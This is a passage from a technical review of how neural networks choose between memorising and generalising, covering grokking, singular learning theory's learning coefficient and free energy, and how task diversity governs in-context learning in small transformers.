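
Grokking now has two broad explanations. In the efficiency account, training ends at whichever solution is more efficient. In the race account, the solution that forms faster appears first. Both predict that more data favours the rule, because it makes memorising slower and less efficient. The benefit of abundant data therefore can't show which account is right.

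Starting networks from different solutions is a better test of whether training favours the solution with smaller weights or the one learned faster. If weight size decides the outcome, networks trained for long enough should reach the same solution whether they start with a memorised list or the rule. If only speed matters, they should keep the solution they started with. In modular addition with weight decay, the evidence favours weight size. Networks that start with a working list switch to the rule on large datasets, and networks that start with a working rule switch to the list on small ones. Song and Ye's experiments do not conflict with this, since they concern whether memorising comes first, not which solution survives.

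Variation between training runs is another possible clue. If a network learns to memorise and to generalise at similar speeds, small differences in the random starting weights can decide which it ends up doing. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) derives this for a network that can either memorise tasks or work them out from examples in its input. Over a range of dataset sizes, the starting weights determine which of the two it does. However, Varma and colleagues also saw large differences between runs, which they attribute to some versions of a circuit being more efficient than others. Variation between runs is therefore weak evidence that learning speed decides the outcome, unless researchers also measure how efficient each solution is.

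Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found signs that both learning speed and limited capacity affect whether a small transformer memorises or generalises. Its training sequences came from $K$ random processes. The network could memorise the processes or estimate the pattern afresh from each sequence. Below a lower threshold for $K$, the network memorised first. Between the lower threshold and a higher one, it generalised first but memorised later if training continued. Above the higher threshold, it apparently could no longer store the processes reliably and kept generalising. The relative speed of learning the two solutions explains the lower threshold, and limited capacity explains the higher one. An experimenter who stopped training early with $K$ between the thresholds could therefore wrongly conclude that the network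 would keep generalising.

A more decisive experiment would change the speed of learning without changing the efficiency of either solution, then train until the network stopped changing. If only the delay changed, that would show that efficiency determines which solution the network ends up with, while learning speed affects only when it gets there. This distinction matters for the Bayesian explanation because an ideal Bayesian learner favours some solutions over others but has no learning speeds. A network that finds the rule only because memorising is too slow may look like such a learner without favouring the same solutions.

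### The search for grokking in language models

Language models usually see most of their training text only once, so they have little opportunity to keep training on examples they have already fitted. They also train on far more data than the networks that grok. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), transformers given enough examples of facts in combination did as well when training stopped once they had fitted the data as they did after grokking. The long delay before a network generalises may therefore result mainly from scarce data. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed as of June 2025.

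Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, reported a more local version of grokking in OLMoE, a language model with seven billion parameters. They examined ten stages of its training and counted a text as memorised once its loss was low and stable. Different groups of texts reached this point at different times. Accuracy on related test questions rose later, and the delay was longer for groups memorised later. They found no single jump across all the data. Their evidence for the delays is limited because they grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, which builds a jump into each group's accuracy curve. A low loss on text the model has seen at most once may also reflect generalisation rather than memorising.

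In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues came closer to a real split between training and test examples. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether each gave a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. They separated the sentences by whether a key phrase, such as "this sketch" or the incorrect "this sketches", had occurred word for word in the training text. For five types of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy on the sentences with familiar phrases 100 to 900 training steps earlier than on the rest. Dividing the same sentences at random did not produce this lag.

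The number of bits the models needed to predict the unfamiliar phrases also fell mostly during this lag. This is consistent with the models learning a grammatical pattern, but they may have seen the same pattern in other phrases. The familiar phrases may also contain more common words, which would make them easier to predict from the start. The lags are short compared with those in modular arithmetic, and the researchers chose types of grammar in which they could measure a transition. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that no study has shown that the quantitative results on grokking apply to large-scale pretraining.

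Large models do not always keep a general solution once they have it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested the OLMo3 and Apertus models at successive points in training on questions where a superficial pattern suggests the wrong answer. In one test, the answers to the example sums in the prompt were 1, 2 and 3, but the correct answer to the next was 8. The OLMo3 model with 32 billion parameters got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Larger models did better but showed the same swings on harder tasks.

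These lapses involve copying patterns from the prompt, not recalling training examples, so they are not grokking in reverse. Still, they suggest that a model that finds the more efficient general solution doesn't always keep it. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and superficial circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training text may determine which dominates. One further step of training barely changed the answers, and averaging five successive versions of the model reduced the swings but didn't eliminate them.

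## 2023 to 2026: why simple functions fill more of a network's parameter space

In the Oxford experiments, individual simple functions took up far more of parameter space than complex ones, even without weight decay or any other penalty. The measurements did not show why this happens.

### Spare bits and spare parameters

A preference for simple functions can arise without anyone building it in. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) considers a learner that gives equal probability to every program of a fixed length. Suppose the length is 1,000 bits, and the machine ignores any bits after the ones it needs. A rule that needs 100 bits leaves 900 free, so $2^{900}$ programs compute it. A list that needs 300 bits leaves 700 free, so $2^{700}$ programs contain it. The rule is therefore $2^{200}$ times as probable as the list. Solomonoff's prior gives the same ratio, but this learner started with no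 preference between programs.

Networks have spare parameters instead of spare bits. If all the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the function. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. In many networks, so does doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it. A function that uses only part of the network leaves more of this freedom than one that needs every parameter set precisely.

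### The learning coefficient

Statisticians call a model singular if different parameter settings give the same predictions, or if some small changes to the parameters have no first-order effect on the predictions. Neural networks are singular, so MacKay's bell-shaped approximation to the posterior fails. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models and set it out in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. Since about 2023, researchers have applied the theory to deep networks, including small language models and transformers that learn regression from examples in their input.

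Watanabe's theory measures how quickly the region of good parameters shrinks as one demands a better fit. Take a solution $w^*$ and consider the nearby parameters whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the loss at $w^*$. For small $\varepsilon$, the volume of this region is approximately

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. The constant $c$ and the whole number $m$ matter less as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

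Four two-parameter models illustrate what $\lambda$ measures. In each, both parameters range from −1 to 1, and the best fit is at zero. The table gives the share of this square of parameter values where the excess loss is below each limit.

| Excess loss | Share within 0.0001 | Share within 0.00000001 | $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | 0.0079% | 0.00000079% | 1 |
| $w_1^2$ | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 |
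| $w_1^2 w_2^2$ | 5.6% | 0.10% | 1/2 |
| $w_1^4$ | 10% | 1% | 1/4 |

In the first model, both parameters have to be right, and $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, as in classical statistics. The second model ignores $w_2$. In the third, the two parameters multiply each other, as weights in successive layers do, so either one can be large if the other is close to zero. The fourth ignores $w_2$ and depends on $w_1$ only through its square, so $w_1$ only has to be roughly right. The effective number of parameters is $2\lambda$, which is 2 for the first model, 1 for the second and third, and 1/2 for the fourth. A single network can have different values of $\lambda$ at different solutions.

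### Free energy

With $n$ examples, a learner can barely distinguish parameters whose average losses differ by less than about $1/n$. The fraction of the prior that still fits is then roughly $V(1/n)$, which shrinks as $n^{-\lambda}$. This is MacKay's Occam factor for singular models. Watanabe's free energy $F_n$ is the negative logarithm of the evidence, and Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, give his formula for it as

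$$F_n = nL + \lambda \ln n + \text{smaller terms}$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example at the solution. The units are nats, which are bits measured with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The region around a solution has a posterior probability proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, so the region with the lowest free energy dominates.

An ordinary parameter adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, which with a million examples means a penalty of 6.9 nats, or about 10 bits. The penalty grows with the number of examples $n$ because more data justify stating the parameter more precisely, whereas the length of a program in Solomonoff's theory stays fixed.

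Suppose two solutions have the same loss after a million examples, but one has a $\lambda$ of 10 and the other a $\lambda$ of 50. Their free energies differ by $40 \times \ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or about 553 nats, so the simpler solution is $10^{240}$ times as probable if the smaller terms are negligible. If the simpler solution's loss were instead higher by 0.001 nats per example, that would add 1,000 nats to its free energy over the million examples, and the more complex solution would be more probable.

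| Examples | Simpler solution saves (nats) | Worse fit costs (nats) | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 368 | 10 | simpler |
| 100,000 | 461 | 100 | simpler |
| 527,000 | 527 | 527 | equal |
| 1,000,000 | 553 | 1,000 | more complex |

The more complex solution overtakes the simpler one near 527,000 examples. Marty and colleagues calculated similar crossover points, but here the penalty for complexity grows slowly with the data. Murfet and Troiani point out that a wrong program with a small $\lambda$ can therefore beat a correct one until the dataset is large enough.

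### Estimating λ in a trained network

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Edmund Lau and colleagues devised an estimator that uses the loss near the trained parameters instead. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, write it as

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\text{average of } L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)\big)$$

The average covers the parameters $w$ that a noisy form of gradient descent visits, starting from the trained parameters $w^*$. Random noise pushes the parameters away, the gradient pulls them back wherever the loss rises, and an extra term keeps them close to $w^*$. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the gradient pulls.

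Ignoring the extra term, one can check the formula on a single parameter $w$. An excess loss of $w^2$ has an average of $1/(2n\beta)$, which gives an estimate of 1/2, while an excess loss of $w^4$ has an average of $1/(4n\beta)$, which gives 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to the estimate.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked this estimate while two-layer networks with 1,024 hidden units learned addition modulo 53, and averaged the results over 100 random starting points. The networks fitted the training examples almost at once. The estimated $\lambda$ then rose to a peak and fell as accuracy on held-out pairs climbed, even though the estimate used only training data. It kept falling after training and held-out accuracy had levelled off, while a standard measure of the loss's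 curvature began to rise again.

The measured curve falls, which suggests that the rule is the simpler solution, but the formulas that Cullen and colleagues derived don't establish this. For a network of this size, the formulas give a $\lambda$ of at most 27,136 for memorising and a $\lambda$ of 80,896 for a typical general solution. The two values are hard to compare because the first is calculated with the hidden layer frozen and counts only the output weights. Cullen and colleagues also say that trained networks may have a $\lambda$ below the second value.

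They also found that the final $\lambda$ grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width learned to add. So the same rule can have a different $\lambda$ in different networks.

### Compression and volume in language models

Urdshals and colleagues connected $\lambda$ to minimum description length. They proved that, if the model can express the true distribution, some two-part code can send $n$ examples using about $\lambda \log n$ more than the ideal length. For an ordinary model with $d$ parameters, this extra length is the classical $\frac{d}{2}\log n$.

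A less formal argument links $\lambda$ to rounding, which is a common way to compress networks. The more room there is around a solution, the more coarsely one can round its parameters before the loss rises by $\varepsilon$. The number of bits each parameter needs is roughly

$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, that comes to five bits if $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters and one bit if it is a tenth.

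They tested the link on Pythia, a family of open language models with saved stages of training, using models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At each stage they rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Stages with a higher estimated $\lambda$ needed finer rounding. Linear fits had an $R^2$ of 0.98, though they excluded some stages. The agreement is useful because nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large transformer, and the estimates are sensitive to the settings of the noisy search.

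In the Pythia models, $\lambda$ rose during training, but in the addition networks it eventually fell. These results are compatible because the language models kept learning more about their text, which fixed more of their parameters, while the addition networks replaced one solution with another that fitted the same examples.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated volume directly rather than the rate at which it shrinks. They put the chance that random initial parameters would behave almost exactly like the trained Pythia model with 31 million parameters at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$, which corresponds to describing the trained network in 1.2 billion bits. Their method tends to underestimate volumes, so the true description may be shorter. They also found that language models become more complex as they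 train. Networks that had overfitted and generalised badly occupied smaller regions than networks that generalised well, as they should if the volume explanation is correct.

### Simple programs and short programs

A solution with a low $\lambda$ need not have a short description in the ordinary sense. Murfet and Troiani show this with programs for a Turing machine, building on *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021). They suppose that the machine may misread each entry in a program's code with some small probability. These probabilities are continuous parameters, so every correct program has a $\lambda$, which depends on how misreadings affect its output.

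An entry that never affects the output adds nothing to $\lambda$, which favours short programs. Suppose instead that the machine reads an entry several times. If a single misreading makes the answer wrong, the probability of a wrong answer grows in proportion to the error probability $w$. The excess loss grows as the square of that probability, so it grows as $w^2$, and the entry contributes 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the program can correct one misreading but not two, the probability of a wrong answer grows as $w^2$ and the excess loss as $w^4$, so the entry contributes only 1/4.

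More generally, suppose errors can occur in $d$ ways and the program gives the right answer despite any combination of up to $C$ errors. Then

$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}$$

A program with 100 possible errors, each with its own independent effect on the output, has a $\lambda$ of 50. A longer program with 150 possible errors that can correct any two of them has a $\lambda$ of at most 25. The longer program therefore counts as simpler, because it tolerates more errors.

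The bound applies only to the errors that one chooses to allow. No program can correct a mistake in its last step, and the entries that carry out the correction may themselves be misread. Murfet and Troiani therefore do not claim that error correction lowers $\lambda$ when every kind of error is possible.

They also analysed a small program that checks whether a string contains the letter A. Its code has 30 independent directions of error, but only four of them raised the loss to second order when the program ran for two steps on the six possible strings of one or two letters. Another program for the same task could have a different $\lambda$, so a Bayesian learner may assign more probability to one way of computing a function than to another, even when their outputs are identical.

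### A low λ does not guarantee a simple function

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) objects that the theory does not establish whether the functions with a low $\lambda$ are the ones that generalise. In some models, complicated functions fill the most parameter space. For example, a model with one parameter can have the output $(2w - w^2)\,h(x)$, where $h$ is arbitrarily complicated. At $w = 0$ the output is always zero, and a small change in $w$ alters it in proportion to the change, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. At $w = 1$ the output is $h(x)$, and a small change in $w$ alters it only in proportion to the square of the change, so $\lambda$ is 1/4. With enough data, a Bayesian learner using this model gives the complicated function a larger share of the posterior than that function would get if its $\lambda$ were 1/2.

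Skalse's example was a polynomial with redundant parameters. Daniel Murfet replied that it was unclear which function had the lower $\lambda$ in that case, but agreed that such models exist. In his view, $\lambda$ measures how hard a function is to represent in a particular model, and was never meant to measure the function's complexity independently of any model.

This reply narrows what the theory can explain. The theory shows why training tends to find functions that fill more of the parameter space, but explaining why those functions are so often simple requires a further fact about neural networks. Skalse thinks simple functions probably do fill more of the parameter space in real networks, and that evidence from random sampling already shows this without Watanabe's mathematics.

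Bushnaq asks whether the volume a function fills in a network's parameter space matches its program length in general. A function that fills much of parameter space probably has a fairly short program, since a computer can simulate a network. The converse, that functions with short programs fill large volumes, is probably false for arbitrary architectures. Polynomials with adjustable coefficients, for example, cannot imitate a general computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but Bushnaq was unable to prove the match for them, because unused parameters must be free to take any value, and in a real network a large stray weight can disturb the rest of the computation.

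### Finite data and gradient descent

Watanabe's formula becomes exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. Skalse argues that this is the wrong case to study, because older theory already explains why learners generalise when data are unlimited. Dmitry Vaintrob adds in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* that in networks with many parameters the approximation error can be enormous for any realistic amount of data. As a mild example, the second and third models in the table of two-parameter models have the same $\lambda$, but at a tolerance of 0.0001 the third has more than five times as much room.

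One reply is to use the volume at a fixed tolerance instead of the exponent. Bushnaq derived a bound of this kind that holds for any number of examples. Suppose some setting of the network predicts the data well, and a share $v$ of parameter space gives predictions within $\varepsilon$ bits of it on every possible input. Over $n$ examples, the Bayesian learner's expected total loss exceeds that of the good setting by at most

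$$n\varepsilon + \log_2\frac{1}{v}$$

bits. If $v$ is $2^{-1000}$ and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the excess over 10,000 examples is at most 1,100 bits, or 0.11 bits each. The bound doesn't require new cases to come from the training distribution, but it does require a setting that predicts well on those cases too. Matching predictions on every input is also a stricter condition than matching them on average, so $v$ may be very small.

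The other main doubt is that the theory describes Bayesian learning, whereas networks learn by gradient descent. In the free energy formula, $n$ is the number of examples, but a network that groks trains for longer on the same examples, so $n$ stays fixed. Cullen and colleagues therefore use $\lambda$ only to say which solution a Bayesian learner would prefer, and leave the timing of the switch to be explained by the dynamics of training. They note that gradient descent with small random batches can behave much like sampling from a posterior, but no complete theory connects the two yet.

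Skalse does not share this doubt and cites the Oxford comparison of gradient descent with Bayesian sampling, though the two methods agreed much less well when some labels were random. Scherlis and Belrose think that training a real network is probably not exact Bayesian sampling. One noisy version of gradient descent would sample exactly in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. They propose the weaker hypothesis that training ends in each low-loss region with a frequency roughly proportional to the region's share of the prior, even if it does not sample fairly within the region.

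## 2023 to 2026: how the variety of training tasks decides between list and rule

Watanabe's theory predicts which of two solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer, but in most networks nobody can write down both solutions to check the prediction. Small transformers trained on many related tasks are an exception, because researchers can calculate what a perfect list of the tasks and a perfect general rule would each predict, then compare both with the transformer's output throughout training.

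### Recognising a task or working it out

In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. If a prompt gives a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, a language model will usually supply the French. Tom Brown and colleagues first observed this in 2020 in GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text. Such a model might recognise a task it stored during training, or it might work out the task from the examples. Here, memorising means storing the training tasks rather than single examples.

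Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, separated the two possibilities with a simple kind of task. Each task is a hidden set of eight weights, $w$. Each example consists of eight random input numbers, $x$, and a target $y$, which is the weighted sum of the inputs plus some noise:

$$y = w^\top x + \text{noise}$$

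The transformer received up to 16 examples of one task and predicted each target from the examples before it. Before training, the researchers drew $D$ tasks from a bell-shaped distribution, and every training sequence came from one of these tasks. The inputs and noise were new for each sequence, so the transformer never received the same sequence twice.

A perfect list holds all $D$ tasks. It compares the examples so far with each stored task $w_i$ and predicts with a weighted average of the tasks, in which the weight of $w_i$ is proportional to

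$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_i^\top x_j)^2\Big)$$

The noise variance $\sigma^2$ was 0.25, so a stored task whose squared errors add up to 0.5 gets almost 3,000 times the weight of one whose errors add up to 4.5. No other method has a lower expected loss on the training tasks than this weighting.

The general rule is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples alone:

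$$\hat w = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here $X$ holds the inputs seen so far, $y$ holds the targets, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This method is the best for new tasks from the bell-shaped distribution, and its formula does not depend on the number of tasks in the training set.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences and varied how many tasks the sequences came from. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the list, doing well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression.

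The team then increased the number of sequences without adding tasks. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra sequences favoured the list. Above the threshold, they brought the transformer closer to ridge regression, on the training tasks as well as on new ones, even though it was seeing more of each training task. At $2^{15}$ tasks the transformer saw about 3,900 sequences from each task, so the tasks were not rare.

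The transformer also beat a blurred version of the list, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that it had only a blurred memory of the tasks. To make this version, the researchers spread each stored task into a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks.

The threshold depends on the network and the problem. For a smaller transformer, it was between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks, and making the network wider or deeper raised it. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. For tasks with 8, 16 and 32 weights, the threshold was roughly $2^{14}$, $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$. It therefore only roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, whereas the number of stored tasks needed to cover the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights.

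The paper's title calls this behaviour non-Bayesian. A Bayesian learner who knew that only $D$ tasks existed would use the list at any value of $D$, because the list always has a lower loss on those tasks than the rule. Above the threshold, the transformer had a higher training loss than the list would have given.

### General ability that fades with more training

A transformer that has learned to use its context may later lose that ability. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input had eight labelled images followed by one to classify, and during training some of the eight always showed the same character as the one to classify. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could either copy the label from the context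 or remember it.

To see which it did, the researchers gave the characters new, arbitrary labels that only the context revealed. Accuracy on this test rose during training and later fell back, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

Variety slowed the decline, and the number of different characters mattered more than the number of images of each. With 256,000 labelled images in total, 12,800 characters with 20 images each gave a higher peak and a slower decline than 1,600 characters with 160 images each. Deeper networks lost the ability about as quickly as shallow ones. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline altogether, much as weight decay helps networks learn the rule in modular addition.

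### The odds of memorising

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explained both the threshold and the fading ability with one formula. It compared transformers with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor, $M$, assumes the current task is one of the $D$ training tasks and averages their predictions, weighted by how well each task fits the context. The generalising predictor, $G$, assumes only that the task comes from the wider distribution that produced the training tasks.

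They used three settings:

- **Regression.** This is the experiment described above, with the list as $M$ and ridge regression as $G$.
- **Balls and urns.** Each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the transformer predicts the next ball drawn. $M$ works out which known urn the balls probably come from. $G$ counts the balls of each type and adds one to each count. If there are eight types and four of the first ten balls are red, it gives red a probability of 5/18.
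- **Classification.** The transformer sees noisy items with labels and must label one more. $M$ compares the new item with all the items from training, while $G$ copies the labels of similar items in the context.

For training data $S$, Bayes' rule gives the log odds of the two predictors:

$$\ln\frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(G\mid S)} = \ln\frac{P(S\mid M)}{P(S\mid G)} + \ln\frac{P(M)}{P(G)}$$

The last term contains the preference for simplicity. Wurgaft and colleagues give each predictor $Q$ a prior probability proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^\beta}$, where $K(Q)$ is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. With $\beta = 1$ this is essentially Solomonoff's prior, and a smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty on long descriptions. The prior log odds are then

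$$-\ln 2\,\big(K(M)^\beta - K(G)^\beta\big)$$

which they abbreviate to $-\Delta K(D)^\beta$.

The other term on the right measures fit. Let $\Delta L(D)$ be the average loss of $G$ on the training tasks minus that of $M$. An ideal learner would add this difference to the log odds with each example. Networks learn less efficiently, and their loss typically approaches its final level as $A/n^\alpha$ after $n$ training steps. Wurgaft and colleagues add up these amounts to estimate how much evidence a network has taken in after $N$ steps:

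$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{A}{n^\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}$$

They then replace $N$ with an effective number of examples, $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$, in which $\gamma$ absorbs the constants. The log odds of memorising become

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^\beta$$

This step is partly heuristic. In the derivation, $\gamma$ depends on a predictor's loss, which can change with $D$, but the formula treats it as a constant.

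The posterior probability of $M$ is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$. The transformer's predicted output is an average of the two predictors, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

### More tasks against more training

Adding tasks lowers $\eta$ in two ways. $M$ stores every task, so its description gets longer as $D$ grows, while the description of $G$ stays the same length. The stored tasks also fill the space of possible tasks more densely, so the two predictors' outputs become more similar and $\Delta L$ shrinks.

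More training on the same tasks leaves $\Delta K^\beta$ and $\Delta L$ unchanged but increases $N$. As long as the list predicts the training tasks better than the rule does, the evidence for the list eventually outweighs the penalty for its longer description. The table shows both effects for invented values, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| Tasks | $\Delta L$ | $\Delta K^\beta$ | Log odds of memorising after 40,000 steps | Steps until the odds are even |
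|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.4 | 40 | +40 | 10,000 |
| 256 | 0.2 | 80 | −40 | 160,000 |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 160 | −140 | 2,560,000 |

After 40,000 steps, the learner with 64 tasks has switched to the list, and the other two still use the rule. An experimenter who stopped there would find a threshold between 64 and 256 tasks.

This list predicts the training distribution better than the rule does, unlike the list in modular addition. More data from the same source therefore favour the list, as they favoured the photographer rule in the bird example.

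### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on between 4 and 4,096 tasks, with 11 runs for each combination of network width, context length and task dimension. Each set of runs gave a map of how behaviour varied with the number of tasks and training steps. The researchers fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ separately to each of the 72 maps, using 80% of its points and keeping the rest to check the predictions.

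The formula predicted the transformers' outputs closely without any information about their weights. The mean $R^2$ was 0.97 in regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 in classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns. An earlier method fitted the blend of the two predictors separately at every point, which would take more than 900 parameters for many of the maps.

All three constants were necessary. With $\beta$ fixed at 1, the formula penalised complexity far more than the transformers did, so the fit doesn't support Solomonoff's prior in its original form. Without $\alpha$, the formula predicted memorising much too early.

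The complexity estimates are rough. The researchers compressed the Python code for each predictor, together with any stored tasks, using four standard programs and took the smallest result. This method doesn't account for the possibility that some operations are easier for a transformer to implement than others. The estimate failed in three classification conditions, where the code for $M$ and $G$ compressed to about the same size, yet the transformers clearly tended to memorise when there were few tasks. The researchers made the formula fit by multiplying the code size of $G$ by five in those conditions.

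Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with the width of the layers that process each position. This may mean that larger networks penalise complexity less, but $\beta$ also absorbs errors in the complexity estimates, so it isn't a direct measurement of the networks' prior. Raventós and colleagues found a similar trend when they enlarged their small transformer, which then needed more tasks to reach the threshold.

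### When the rule is lost

Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time at which the transformer should switch from the rule to the list:

$$N^* = \big(\Delta K^\beta \,/\, (\gamma\,\Delta L)\big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

As $D$ grows, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, so the time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with balls and urns, training for 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million steps on 512. The observed times followed the predicted curve at first, but the last two switches came later than predicted. If the two predictors became nearly identical, $\Delta L$ would approach zero and the rule could last indefinitely.

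Raventós and colleagues had measured a different time, the step at which a transformer came closest to ridge regression before moving away, and found that it grew only as about $D^{0.47}$. Both results can hold, because a transformer can start to drift towards the list long before the list dominates its predictions.

The two teams disagree about what happens above the threshold. When Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training time of their small transformer to 2 million steps, the threshold stayed where it was, and they concluded that learning works differently on either side of it. Wurgaft and colleagues found that regression transformers trained on 256 or 512 tasks moved closer to ridge regression but approached the list even faster. On their account, the threshold is the number of tasks above which the switch from rule to list takes longer than the experiment. Neither team trained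 long enough to settle the matter.

With a constant step size, many transformers also stayed closer to the rule than the formula predicts, stopping partway between the two predictors instead of ending at the list. Gradually reducing the step size could bring them closer to the list, but this effect was fragile. In regression, it appeared when the step size rose to its peak over 500 steps and largely disappeared when the rise took 5,000.

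### The same trade-off in parameter space

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar formula from Watanabe's theory. With $n$ examples, the log odds of the list over ridge regression are approximately

$$n\,\Delta L - \Delta\lambda\,\ln n$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the learning coefficient of the list minus that of ridge regression. This is the trade-off from the free energy formula, so a simple but less accurate solution can come first and a complex, accurate one later.

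The two-layer transformers trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the list, and those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression. With between 16 and 128 tasks, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The formula accounts for this if the list is simpler than ridge regression when there are very few tasks and more complex when there are many. The estimated learning coefficients of the trained networks were consistent with this. They rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number where transformers began to approach ridge regression and then move away. Above 32 tasks, however, the estimate for the list unexpectedly levelled off, perhaps because the transformers had not fully learned the list.

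Carroll and colleagues could measure the complexity only of networks that resembled the ideal predictors, not of the predictors themselves, so they tested trends rather than exact outputs. Their formula implies that networks should always end up using the list, but transformers above the threshold never moved from ridge regression to the list. They don't settle why, but suggest limited capacity, too little training or a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning.

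### Competing circuits

The posterior odds depend on how well each predictor fits and how complex it is, but they don't separately account for how quickly a network can learn each one. Gibson and colleagues examined the internals of small transformers to see what the two solutions consist of, and found that speed also matters. Their tasks were ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one.

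The transformer implemented the general rule with an induction head, a circuit spread over two layers. The first layer attached a copy of the previous state to each state. The second layer used these copies to find earlier occurrences of the current state and read off what followed them. The memorising circuit condensed the whole sequence into a set of numbers identifying the chain, then looked up that chain's stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced these numbers with those from a different chain, the transformer predicted as if it were seeing that chain.

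The lower of the researchers' two thresholds, at about 94 chains, separates transformers that memorise first from those that generalise first. When they slowed the learning of the induction head without changing what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose tenfold. They suggest that whichever circuit predicts better early on gains influence over the output, which leaves the other with a weaker training signal. A small early advantage can then decide which solution appears first, as in modular arithmetic.

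When the list and the rule are closely matched, chance decides which one a network learns. Of 64 transformers trained on the same 94 chains from different starting weights, some formed the induction head early and others never formed it within 50,000 steps. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula gives a single blend of list and rule for a given $N$ and $D$, so it can't predict which runs will form the head. It could account for a change in learning speed only with new values for its fitted constants.

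Above the upper threshold, at about 7,000 chains, the transformer seems to keep the rule however long it trains. Below it, the time before the transformer began to memorise grew steeply with the number of chains, roughly quadrupling each time the distance to the threshold halved. Gibson and colleagues trace the threshold mainly to the part of the network that turns the chain's identity into probabilities. Such a threshold would explain why some transformers keep the rule even though the list has a lower loss. Its existence is extrapolated, because nobody can train a network forever to confirm that it never memorises.

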